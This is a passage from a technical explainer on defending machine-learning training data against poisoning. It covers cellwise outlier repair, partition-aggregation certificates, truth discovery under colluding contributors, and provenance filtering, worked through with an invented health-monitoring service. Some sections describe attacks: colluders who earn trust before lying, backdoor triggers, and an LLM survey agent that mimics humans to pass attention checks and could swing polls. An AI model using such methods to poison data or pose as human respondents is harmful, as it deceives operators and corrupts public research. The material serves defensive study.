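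One record contains a wristband reading of 95, a pulse of 75 and 150 steps. On the common scale these are 2, 0 and −1, so none is extreme enough for step 2 to remove. The wristband's own value suggests 2, the monitor suggests 0.8 · 0 = 0, and the step count suggests 0.6 · (−1) = −0.6. Their weighted average is

(1 · 2 + 0.8 · 0 + 0.6 · (−0.6)) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) = 0.68.

Step 5 multiplies this by about 1.27, which gives 0.87, or 84 beats per minute. The wristband reading is 11 beats higher, while the typical gap in honest records is 3 beats. Its score is 3.8, so the method flags it. The monitor and the step count score −1.6 and −2.4, so they pass.

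The replacement value of 84 is still too high because the false reading contributed to it. Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche suggest treating the flagged values as missing and repeating steps 4 to 6. In this example, the second round lowers the replacement to about 72.

The method fits only two columns at a time because a record is more likely to contain a false value when more columns are included. A robust fit to q columns needs more than half of the records to be clean in all q. If false values are spread evenly, a fit to two columns can tolerate up to 29 per cent of values being false, but the limit falls to 13 per cent with five columns and 3.4 per cent with 20.

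Detect Deviating Cells does not need most records to be clean, and it works even when there are more features than records. Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche's laptop took about a minute to run it on 180 samples of old glass with 750 measurements each. Its advantage over checking each column separately depends on the columns being related. In simulations with 200 records and 20 features, it did about as well as separate checks when correlations were low, and better when some were high.

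The columns also have to be numerical, take more than a few different values and be roughly normally distributed apart from the outliers, so the method cannot check the yes-or-no label in the invented service. A version in *RobPy* (2024), a Python package for robust statistics, can check a single new record against patterns it has already learned, so an operator could screen records as they arrive.

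### Finding the fewest values to change

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2019), in *Handling cellwise outliers by sparse regression and robust covariance*, proposed a method called cellHandler that uses the relations between all the features at once. It measures how unusual a record z is by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ contains the average of each feature and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly every two features vary together. This distance is large for an unlikely combination of values, even if each value is ordinary.

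The method then looks for a small change δ that makes the record ordinary again, by minimising

D²(z − δ) + λ Σ wⱼ|δⱼ|.

The second term adds up (Σ) how far each feature's value has to move, which favours changing only a few values. The weight wⱼ is smaller for values that are already extreme, because they have further to move. As λ decreases, more values begin to move, and the order in which they start moving shows which ones are most suspicious.

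cellHandler works through the values in that order and replaces each with what the remaining features predict. It flags a value if replacing it reduces D² by more than 6.63, which would happen by chance only 1 per cent of the time in clean, normally distributed data.

In the example, the record starts with a D² of 15.7.

| Value replaced | Remaining D² | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wristband heart rate | 1.6 | 14.2 |
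| Monitor pulse | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| Step count | 11.1 | 4.6 |

The method therefore flags the wristband reading and changes it from 95 to 73. It then stops, because no further change could reduce D² by 6.63 or more.

The operator usually has to estimate the covariance matrix from the contaminated table. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw start with a rough robust estimate, flag suspicious values, treat them as missing and re-estimate the matrix, repeating these steps until the estimate stabilises. By default, they flag at most 25 per cent of any column so that enough values remain. If an attacker falsified half of a column, at least half of the false values would go unflagged.

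cellHandler was tested on 400 simulated records with 20 features, in which 20 per cent of the values were false. Many of the false values were ordinary on their own but formed unlikely combinations. cellHandler found a larger share of them than three existing methods, including Detect Deviating Cells. When the false values were more extreme, some of the other methods raised fewer false alarms than cellHandler.

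cellHandler needs more records than features and assumes that the data form a roughly elliptical cloud. In their later overview, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw recommend it over Detect Deviating Cells for complex errors when these conditions hold. It is slower, but on 1,000 records with 50 features it still took only 0.56 seconds, compared with 0.015.

### Unusual values that are true

Both methods also flag true values that don't fit the usual pattern. When Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche analysed French men's death rates from 1816 to 2010, Detect Deviating Cells flagged the rates for young men during the Franco-Prussian War and both world wars, which were unusual but real.

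Raymaekers and Rousseeuw applied cellHandler to urine tests of 512 children aged ten or younger. One of the 16 substances they examined is a marker of tobacco smoke. Fewer than 2 per cent of the children had a marker value that was unusual on its own, but cellHandler flagged 11 per cent because the value was unusual given the child's other results. The share of children with a raised value was 4.7 per cent in homes where no adult smoked and 72.7 per cent where two adults smoked indoors. Automatically replacing the flagged values would have removed much of this evidence of passive smoking.

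### How redundancy limits the damage

In *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2021) calculated how much an operator can gain from related features. Their attacker sees the whole table and can hide or replace a share α of its values, wherever this does the most harm. The operator wants to estimate the average of each of the d features.

If the features are normally distributed and none can be calculated from the others, the error of even the best method is of order

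α · d,

which means a constant multiple of α · d in the worst case. The error is the Mahalanobis distance between the estimated and true averages. The number of features matters because the attacker can spoil a record by changing just one value.

Redundancy reduces the error. Suppose a few underlying quantities determine all the features exactly. Let m be the smallest number of features that would have to disappear before the remaining ones no longer determined the whole record. The error of the best method is then of order

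α · d/m.

For example, three perfect heart-rate monitors and three perfect thermometers give d = 6 features. An operator can recover any two lost readings from the other four, but can't recover the heart rate if all three heart-rate readings are lost, so m = 3. If 1 per cent of the values are false, α · d is 0.06 and α · d/m is 0.02.

The operator gets this benefit only by repairing the values before estimating the averages. Liu and colleagues point out that robust methods that ignore the relations between features still have an error of order α · d. Such methods may discard or downweight a whole record even when its correct values would be enough to repair the false one.

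Missing values are fairly easy to repair when the operator knows how the features are related, because the remaining values give a set of equations to solve. If the relations are unknown, the operator has to learn them from the damaged table. This is impossible if the attacker can hide an entire column, which is only 1/d of the values in a table with d columns.

In tests on five real datasets, the researchers hid the lowest values in each column and filled the gaps using patterns in the rest of the data. On three datasets, including one from wearable sensors, this always gave more accurate averages than taking the mean or median of the remaining values in each column. On the other two, it helped when few values were missing but could fail when many were missing. Deleting every incomplete record did worse than using the column means or medians.

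False values are harder to repair because the operator doesn't know which ones to replace. Liu and colleagues proved that exact repair is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. An operator can easily try every possible set of false values with six features, which have only 64 subsets, but 100 features have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. They also give a faster randomised method with a weaker guarantee, but it requires the operator to know the exact relations between the features. Real sensors have measurement errors, so their readings never fit those relations perfectly.

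### When one attacker controls several related features

Even with unlimited computing time, an operator can be sure of repairing a record only if fewer than m/2 of its values are false. With three perfect heart-rate monitors, a majority vote corrects one false reading but picks the wrong value if two false readings agree.

The same problem affects Detect Deviating Cells and cellHandler. Suppose one company makes both the wristband and the blood-pressure monitor, and its software raises both heart rates to 95 in a few chosen records. The phone still correctly counts 150 steps. Detect Deviating Cells gives each heart rate a score of 1.5 and the step count a score of −3.7. It flags only the step count, which is the one true value, and replaces it with about 340. cellHandler makes the same mistake and raises the step count to 500. After this repair, the patient's fast heartbeat appears to be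 the harmless result of physical activity.

If the attacker also controlled the phone, they could make all three values agree, and neither method would flag anything. A similar problem arises when the service turns a written comment into 384 numbers, because they all come from the same text and can support one another even if the comment is a lie. An operator should therefore count how many independent sources support a value, not how many features do. Weighting sources by their past reliability may also help.

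### Separate models for separate features

Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, feature partition aggregation, limits the influence of false values without trying to find them. It divides the features into non-overlapping groups and trains a separate model on each group, using all the records and labels. The models then vote on each new case. A false feature belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

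If the winning answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the prediction has a robustness certificate of

r = ⌊(v₁ − v₂)/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the operator first subtracts one from the gap. The reason for dividing by two is that a changed vote takes one from the winner and can give one to the runner-up.

Suppose nine models vote 7 to 2 that a patient needs a call. The gap is five votes, so the certificate is two. An attacker who corrupts two groups can change the vote to 5 to 4 at most, so the patient still gets the call. Corrupting three groups could reverse the result to 4 to 5.

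The certificate holds even if the attacker falsifies a feature in every training record. It also covers features that the attacker falsifies only when the model is in use, as in the attack in *Is the Trigger Essential?* A feature falsified at both stages counts only once.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on two tables of data. Weather has 128 features, such as date and location, and the task is to predict the temperature to within 3 °C. Ames has 352 features describing houses, and the task is to predict the sale price to within 15 per cent. Because the answers are numbers, the method takes the median of the models' predictions instead of a vote. The certificate shows how many features an attacker could corrupt without pushing the median outside the permitted range.

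| Models | Weather: accuracy | Weather: median certificate | Ames: accuracy | Ames: median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 0 | 88.1% | 0 |
| 5 | 85.3% | 2 | 84.6% | 1 |
| 11 | 82.5% | 3 | 78.5% | 2 |
| 21 | 76.1% | 4 | 65.5% | 3 |
| 31 | 67.1% | 3 | 57.7% | 2 |
| 51 | 55.3% | 1 | 47.1% | None |

A median certificate of four means that at least half of the test predictions were right and would have stayed right if an attacker had corrupted any four features. Weather has about three million training records, so corrupting four features in all of them would create about 12 million false values. This protection lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points compared with a single model. On Ames, getting the best certificate lowers accuracy by 23 points.

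Adding more models eventually reduces the protection as well. With 21 models on Weather, each uses only about six features. With 51, each uses two or three and makes so many mistakes that the correct answer wins by a smaller margin.

Hammoudeh and Lowd assigned the features in these two tables to groups at random, which is risky if one source supplies many features. If a wristband supplied 20 of 128 features and an operator divided all 128 at random among 21 models, the wristband's features would end up in about 14 models on average, enough to control the result. If the operator put all the wristband's features in one group, the wristband could change only one vote.

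Grouping features by source has its own problem, because some sources are more informative than others. The record in the invented service has six features from four sources, so there would be only four models, and the one given only the room temperature would probably do little better than guessing. Even if all four models agreed, the vote would be guaranteed to withstand only one false source, because two could produce a tie.

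### Lost interactions and shared labels

Separate models cannot learn from combinations of features in different groups. Suppose a patient needs a call if the heart rate is high at rest or low during exercise, and that all four combinations of heart rate and activity are equally common. Half of the patients with a high heart rate then need a call, as do half of those with a low one, half of those at rest and half of those exercising. A model with only one of the two features could therefore do no better than guess, while a model with both could always be right.

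The main version of feature partition aggregation also assumes that all the labels are correct. Every model trains on the same labels, so in the worst case one false label could change every vote and invalidate the certificate. This assumption is a serious weakness for the invented service, where patients supply the labels.

Hammoudeh and Lowd describe two ways to protect against false labels as well as false features. An operator can divide both the records and the features among the models, so that each label reaches only one model. The certificate then covers the total number of false features and false labels, but each model has far fewer records to learn from. Alternatively, every model can keep its features from all the records but see the labels of only some of them, and use the rest as unlabelled data. They leave open which would protect better in practice.

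### Splitting by records

Feature partition aggregation grew out of a defense against dishonest contributors who supply whole records. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the records into separate groups, train a model with all the features on each group, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A hash function, which is a fixed calculation on a record's contents, assigns each record to a group, so adding a false record affects only one model and doesn't move any other record to a different group. The certificate is again half the gap in votes, but it counts inserted or deleted records instead of features.

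On MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, at least half of the test images had a certificate against more than 500 inserted images, or about 0.8 per cent of the training set. On CIFAR-10, whose images are more varied, the equivalent number of inserted images was nine, or 0.02 per cent. The certificates cover any kind of false record, including those designed to defeat this defence.

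*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the protection extends to backdoors only if the attacker's hidden mark would not fool a model trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the certificates by using each record in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible if each model learns from as few records as possible. If this unproven conjecture is right, most further progress will have to come from models that need less data.

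Splitting by records and splitting by features protect against different attackers.

| Attack | Splitting by records | Splitting by features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fake accounts add one record each | At most 100 models affected | Every model affected |
| A manufacturer falsifies one feature in every record | Every model affected | One model affected |
| A patient gives one false label | At most two models affected | Every model may be affected |
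| Malicious software scatters false values over most records and all features | Most or all models affected | Every model affected |

Under record splitting, changing one label can affect two models because the hash may move the record to another group. Neither method gives useful certificates against widely scattered false values. Detect Deviating Cells and cellHandler may find many of these values, but they offer no guarantee against an attacker who knows how they work.

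### Grouping records by risk

Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, give each record a risk score based on several signs of poisoning. They use these scores instead of a hash to divide the records among the models, which vote as before. No record is deleted, so an honest patient with unusual readings still contributes to training.

Sorting training data by risk might help because evenly spread poison can reach every model. If an attacker plants 90 false labels and an operator spreads them evenly over nine models, each model trains on ten of them. If the operator could confine all 90 to two models, the other seven would be clean and could outvote those two.

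In experiments on tabular data with two possible labels, Bena and colleagues found their method more robust than existing ensembles, even with a moderate number of models, whereas some ensembles with certificates need more than 1,000. The advantage depended on the training set already being fairly robust.

The attacker in these tests flipped labels to make the model miss cases of one class, but did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew how the risk scores worked could try to create false records that receive low scores. Because the scores depend on the rest of the training data, one false record might also change which groups many honest records are placed in. Levine and Feizi's proof does not cover this possibility, so their certificate does not apply to the new method.

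## Estimating which contributors are reliable

If several people or devices report on the same thing, an operator can estimate both the right answer and each contributor's reliability without knowing either in advance. A city might do this with residents' phones that measure noise on the same streets (crowdsensing), and a model builder might do it with paid workers who label the same texts (crowdsourcing). Contributors who usually agree with the others get more influence. An attacker can exploit this by agreeing with the others on most questions and lying about a few.

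### Truth discovery

Researchers call such algorithms truth discovery. A widely used one, known as CRH (conflict resolution on heterogeneous data), works as follows:

1. Give all contributors the same weight and average their reports on each item.
2. For each contributor u, add up the squared differences between u's reports and the current estimates. Call this total Dᵤ.
3. Set u's weight to wᵤ = log(D/Dᵤ), where D is the sum of everybody's totals.
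4. Estimate each item again as a weighted average of the reports.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose five phones measure the noise on ten streets. Three belong to honest people but are imprecise. On each of the first nine streets, one of these three phones reads 4 decibels too high, one reads 4 too low and one is right. The errors rotate among them, so all three are equally inaccurate overall. On the tenth street, all three correctly read 60 decibels. The other two phones belong to colluders who want the city to believe that the tenth street is noisy.

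If the colluders add 10 decibels to the true level on every street, a plain average is 4 decibels too high. Truth discovery gives the colluders less weight and reduces the error to about 2 decibels, so it works fairly well against crude lying.

The colluders do better if they report the true levels on the first nine streets, which they could measure with a good sound meter, and report 70 decibels on the tenth.

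| Round | Weight of each honest phone | Weight of each colluder | Estimate for the tenth street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 64.0 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 2.43 | 65.6 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 3.06 | 66.3 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 3.46 | 66.6 |
| Final | 1.14 | 3.87 | 66.9 |

The two colluders get 69 per cent of the total weight because they were more accurate than the honest phones on the other nine streets. As the estimate for the tenth street moves towards 70, their reports there look more accurate, which increases their weight further. The final estimate is worse than the plain average of 64, while the median of the five reports would have been exactly right. In a yes-or-no vote about the tenth street with the same weights, the colluders would have outvoted the honest phones by 7.7 to 3.4.

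### Reliability in multiple-choice questions

The Dawid–Skene model, from 1979, is a common choice for answers that fall into categories. It estimates how often each contributor gives each possible answer when a particular answer is true. It alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating these error rates. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) contrasts this with counting each contributor's errors on questions whose answers are already known, which is more direct but requires verified data.

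Because the Dawid–Skene model estimates each worker's error rates, it can use answers from someone who is usually wrong. If a worker answers yes-or-no questions wrongly nine times out of ten, the opposite of their answer is right nine times out of ten. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with 12 annotators, two of them adversaries who did worse than chance. With five annotators per item, a majority vote recovered 87.3 per cent of the true labels, a simpler weighting rule 88.1 per cent and Dawid–Skene 94.4 per cent. Without the adversaries, Dawid–Skene's lead shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

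*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes a similar test in which up to half of the annotators gave random labels. All the methods coped with a few such annotators, and the reliability models' advantage over a majority vote grew with the number of random annotators. But annotators who answer at random rarely agree on a wrong answer, so the test is weak evidence of how the methods would handle collusion.

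### Attacks that earn trust first

*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack on Dawid–Skene by colluding workers. The attack chooses their answers to cause as many errors as possible while also raising their estimated reliability. Earlier studies had mostly assumed that malicious workers answer at random or always disagree with the truth, which gives them a low weight. A companion paper, *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems*, extends the attack to truth discovery with sensor data.

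Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked methods that estimate numbers, including CRH. Their attacker adds false workers and repeatedly adjusts what they report to move the estimates for chosen items as far as possible. The false reports stay within the range of the honest ones, so a simple outlier filter would not detect them. On items where the attack has little chance of success, the false workers report values close to everyone else's, which gives their reports more weight on the other items.

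The researchers used three datasets:

| Data | Contributors | Items | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 500 | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Emotion in short texts, from −100 to 100 | 38 | 700 | 7,000 |
| Temperature forecasts for 88 US cities | 152 | 7,568 | 936,989 |

On the emotion data, the attack used four false workers, 10 per cent of the total, and produced an average squared error of 93.69, which is a typical shift of about 10 points on the 200-point scale. Each of the 60 targeted texts received only one false score and ten honest ones. False workers who picked values at random caused only a slight error. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of false workers to 20 per cent, CRH gave the false workers higher weights than the honest ones.

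This attacker knew the algorithm and every honest report. That can be realistic in crowdsensing, where a platform may publish all the readings. In a second version, the attacker saw only some of the honest reports on the targeted items. This attack was weaker but improved as the attacker saw more reports.

Fang and colleagues proposed two defences. The first sorts the reports on an item by value, divides them into groups, calculates a weighted average for each group and takes the median. With five groups of one phone each, this would give the correct 60 decibels for the tenth street. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most. It reduced the errors further, but the operator has to know how many workers are malicious. It could also remove an honest worker who is the only one to report correctly, since that worker may be among the most influential.

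Neither defence stopped the attack completely. When 30 per cent of the contributors to the weather data were fake, the average squared error with the first defence was still 14.57, which is a typical shift of almost 4 degrees.

### Reputation and trimmed averages

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RDPP-TD*, note that CRH judges contributors only on the current round of reports, so a liar starts the next round without penalty. Their crowdsensing method also uses each contributor's reputation from earlier tasks, and keeps the readings and reputations private. In tests on real-world datasets, it improved data quality by up to 33.3 per cent over earlier methods.

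Reputation scores help against contributors who lie often. But the colluders in the noise example had the best record on nine streets out of ten, so a score based on those streets would give them more influence on the tenth. Attackers could also build a good reputation over several months before exploiting it.

An operator can instead discard the extreme reports without estimating who is reliable. If at most k contributors are malicious, a trimmed mean drops the k highest and the k lowest reports and averages the rest. In the noise example, k is 2, and the only remaining report for the tenth street is 60.

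Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, proved that no other rule has a better worst case in a simplified setting. Each expert says whether an event is likely or unlikely, and the operator turns these reports into a probability. All the honest experts are equally accurate, while the malicious ones know the truth, see the honest reports and can collude. Guo and Kong compare the rule's average error with that of an ideal forecaster who knows how the honest experts' reports are related. If a share γ of the experts is malicious, they add at most a constant multiple of

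γ/(1 − 2γ)

to the gap. This is 0.125 when 10 per cent are malicious and 2 when 40 per cent are, so the limit becomes 16 times as large. The proof also requires γ to stay below a threshold that depends on how informative the honest experts are. The result depends on the share of malicious experts, not their number, so recruiting more people doesn't help if the same share of the new recruits is malicious.

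### Weighting sources by comparison with trusted data

An operator who has some verified records can compare each source with them instead of with the other sources. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, did this for sources that each supply a whole set of training records. They measure how far a source departs from the trusted reference set by its discrepancy,

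d = max |error on the source − error on the reference set|,

where the maximum is over all the models that the operator might train. Suppose one candidate model is wrong on 10 per cent of the reference set. If a source has reversed all its labels, the same model is wrong on 90 per cent of that source's records, so the discrepancy is at least 0.8.

Konstantinov and Lampert proved a limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the best available one. Apart from a term for how flexible the models are, the limit grows with the average discrepancy of the sources, weighted by their influence on training, and with the uncertainty from using too few records. The operator therefore chooses weights αᵢ, which add up to 1, to minimise

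Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the number of records from source i. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set, while the second favours using as many records as possible. The operator chooses λ by testing different values on the reference set.

Suppose three clinics each supply 100 records, their discrepancies are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30, and λ is 1. Equal weights give 0.133 + 0.058 = 0.191. Using only the first two clinics gives 0.050 + 0.071 = 0.121, which is the minimum. Using only one of those two gives 0.150, because the model learns from too few records.

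In their first experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert trained a classifier to recognise positive and negative reviews of an Amazon product, using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of 956 others. Averaged over all 957 products, their method misclassified 28.9 per cent of reviews, compared with 30.1 per cent when training only on the trusted reviews and 31.2 per cent when training on all the reviews equally. The improvement was small, but adding the other products' reviews and treating them all equally had made the classifier worse.

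The second experiment used photographs of animals, divided into a trusted set of 500 and 59 other sources of 500 each. The researchers corrupted some of the sources in six ways, including shuffling the labels and blurring the pictures, and repeated this for 85 classification tasks. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, the method clearly beat training on the trusted set alone in 442 of the 510 combinations of task and corruption type, and was never clearly worse. In at least 502 combinations, it also beat methods that take a median over the sources, which had done reasonably well when fewer than half of the sources were corrupted.

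The method therefore doesn't need an honest majority, but the sources in these tests didn't try to evade it. If an attacker replaces 1 per cent of a source's records with backdoor examples, the error of any model on that source changes by at most one percentage point. With 100 trusted records, chance can shift a measured error rate by several points, so the operator would probably not notice the change.

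Like outlier filters, this method can give honest contributors less influence because they are unusual. In another test, Konstantinov and Lampert trained a classifier for book reviews and added reviews of products such as USB drives and meal replacements. The added reviews were just as genuine, but the method gave them less weight because they were less useful for judging books. In the monitoring service, a clinic that treats many patients on beta blockers might have a high discrepancy and so receive little weight. The operator could verify some of the clinic's records and train a separate model for similar patients, but this would cost more.

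### Crowd workers who use language models

Truth discovery also assumes that contributors make their mistakes independently. Suppose three workers label a review and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. If all three copy their answers from the same language model, which is also wrong 20 per cent of the time, the vote is no more accurate than one worker. Because the three always agree, truth discovery may even rate them as especially reliable.

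*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of whom work on language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 38 had used crowdsourcing to train machine-learning models, and 44 had noticed workers using language models. The most common signs were a typical AI writing style and unusually fast answers. Almost a third of the 44 had seen very similar answers from several workers. Most removed the suspicious answers, but six kept them without any special treatment. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

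These workers may just want to save time. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested a program that completes whole surveys without a person. The program gives each simulated respondent an age, income, education, home state and a memory of its earlier answers. It moves the mouse like a person, pauses as if reading and makes occasional spelling mistakes as it types.

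Survey companies use attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, to catch careless respondents and simple bots. Westwood's program, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, failed only 10 of 6,000 such checks. It also declined 97.7 per cent of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US constitution exactly. A one-sentence instruction to the program to avoid negative answers about China cut the share of simulated respondents who named China as America's main military rival from 86.3 to 11.7 per cent.

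Westwood calculated that adding 10 to 52 false respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, so the false ones would have been roughly 0.6 to 3 per cent of the total. An attacker would still have to get the accounts into the poll. Westwood considers surveys with open enrolment most at risk, and those that recruit people by postal address probably immune.

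### How common automated respondents are

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping many false accounts active on a survey platform. Some platforms track each account's history and devices and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Rothschild and colleagues also criticise Westwood for not releasing the program's code, which prevents others from checking the results. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply.

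Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Most of the flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggests that they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than language models. In a separate test on surveys of known origin, the tool caught all 125 completed by chatbots and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outside researchers test the tool.

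In October 2026, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues published a more open test of seven platforms in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave their detection tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that people rarely failed but AI agents often did. One checked for unnatural typing, and two hid instructions in transparent text that only a program would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five, compared with 6 per cent of respondents on Prolific and 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. Some online respondents who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers.

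The tests caught every agent built by outside experts who had not seen the tests. Another expert, who knew all five tests, built an agent that passed four and did not try to evade the fifth because that would have violated web browsers' terms and conditions. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too expensive for anyone who wants to make money from surveys.

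But an attacker who wants to change the result may accept a loss. At these prices, they would lose about $270 on 52 surveys, plus the cost of building the agent and obtaining the accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that people already buy and sell Mechanical Turk accounts on Facebook.

### When one party controls many accounts

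An attacker can decide the results for individual items while controlling well under half of a platform's accounts. Suppose an operator assigns each item to randomly chosen accounts and takes a majority vote. The table shows how often the attacker would control most of the chosen accounts.

| Share of false accounts | 5 accounts per item | 15 accounts per item |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
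| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

Asking more people helps if most accounts are honest, but makes things worse if most are not. Random assignment also matters because, if contributors can choose their own items, an attacker with 20 per cent of the accounts can send them all to the same item.

Wu and colleagues point out that if more than half of the contributors are malicious, they can make CRH produce any value they like. CRH then gives the honest contributors less weight because they disagree with its estimates. Median-based methods and trimmed means fail in a similar way.

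Fake responses can quickly outnumber genuine ones in a small project. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an online survey about foot care that opened in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. They suspected that AI had generated most of these. The first 32 responses made up only 1.4 per cent of the total, so any method that relied on the majority would have treated the genuine answers as errors.

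An operator can test contributors with questions whose answers are already known, which avoids relying on the majority. These questions expose careless workers and crude bots, but a capable language model may answer them all correctly and still give a false answer on the item the attacker wants to manipulate. The operator needs a separate check for that item, such as using a calibrated meter to verify the reported noise level on a particular street.

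## Using records of origin to find poisoned sources

An operator who knows where each record came from can test a whole source at once by training the model with and without its records. If the model does better without them, the source is suspect. In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed filtering training data this way in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. Until then, operators had mainly used records of origin to investigate attacks after the damage was done.

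### What provenance data contain

A later IBM patent application on the method, *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance* by Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues (2020), lists many kinds of provenance data. They include the device, its firmware version, the user account, the time, the network address, the location, the person who labelled the data and any program that changed it. For one record in the invented monitoring service, they might look like this:

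| Value | Device or account | Software | Time | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Wristband 417 | Firmware 2.4 | 14.45 to 15.00 | Average |
| Step count | Wristband 417 | Firmware 2.4 | Previous day | Sum |
| Room temperature | Air sensor 93 | Firmware 1.1 | 15.00 | None |
| Symptom comment | Patient account 208 | App 5.0 | 14.50 | None |
| Star rating of the last alert | Patient account 208 | App 5.0 | Three days earlier | None |
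| Blood potassium | Clinic laboratory | Analyser 3 | 11 weeks earlier | None |
| Label | Patient account 208 | App 5.0 | 15.40 | None |

The operator chooses one of these details and groups the records that share it. The best choice depends on how the attacker introduced the bad data. The operator can group by device if the attacker broke into a few wristbands, or by firmware version if the attacker corrupted a software update. If one person runs hundreds of accounts, grouping by account produces hundreds of tiny groups, so grouping by network address may work better.

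Some datasets already contain a usable record of origin. Baracaldo and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who misreports credit card transactions. The fraudster can lie about a purchase but cannot change which account the card company charged, so the company can group transactions by account.

### Testing a source against trusted data

If the operator has a trusted reference set, the method works as follows:

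1. Group the untrusted records by the chosen detail, such as the device.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted records, and another on the same records without one group.
3. Compare the two models' accuracy on the trusted reference set.
4. If the model without the group is more accurate, remove the group permanently.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other groups.

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) makes a similar comparison one record at a time. It can miss poisoned data because a single false record among 10,000 may not change any prediction, even if 200 from the same device may together change many. Testing records in groups also takes fewer rounds of training, since 10,000 records from 50 devices need only 50 comparisons. In IBM's tests, testing by group ran about two to three times as fast as an improved version of RONI.

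Removing an honest group can also raise the measured accuracy by chance. With 300 trusted records, one more correct prediction raises accuracy by 0.33 percentage points, which would be enough to discard an honest device under step 4. In their 2018 follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues added a threshold. To set it, they train with and without a sample of trusted records, about as many as one device supplies, and measure how much accuracy normally changes. After 20 such trials, they flag a device only if removing it improves accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation.

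This threshold is still fairly loose. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about 16 per cent of honest devices would exceed it. Raising it to two standard deviations would reduce that to about 2 per cent, but the operator would miss more poisoned devices.

In a network with thousands of devices, removing one device's records may make no visible difference. The follow-up suggests drawing 10 to 20 other devices at random and training on their records, once with the suspect device's records and once without. The operator repeats this several times and averages the results.

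### Testing a source without trusted data

The second version of the method needs no trusted records:

1. Divide each source's records at random, half for training and half for evaluation.
2. Train one model on all the training records, and another without those from one source.
3. Set aside the same source's evaluation records, and compare the two models on the rest.
4. If the model without the source is more accurate, remove the source from both halves permanently.
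5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other sources.

Baracaldo and colleagues show why step 3 is necessary with a small simulation. A logistic regression model predicts a label of 0 or 1 from a single feature x. They drew 200 honest records with an average x of 0 and a variance of 10, and gave each the label 1 with probability

1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The correct boundary between the two labels is therefore at x = 0. The attacker's source adds 10 records at x = 10 and 20 at x = 1, all labeled 0. These false records move the boundary to x = 2.84, so the model predicts 0 for many cases that should be 1.

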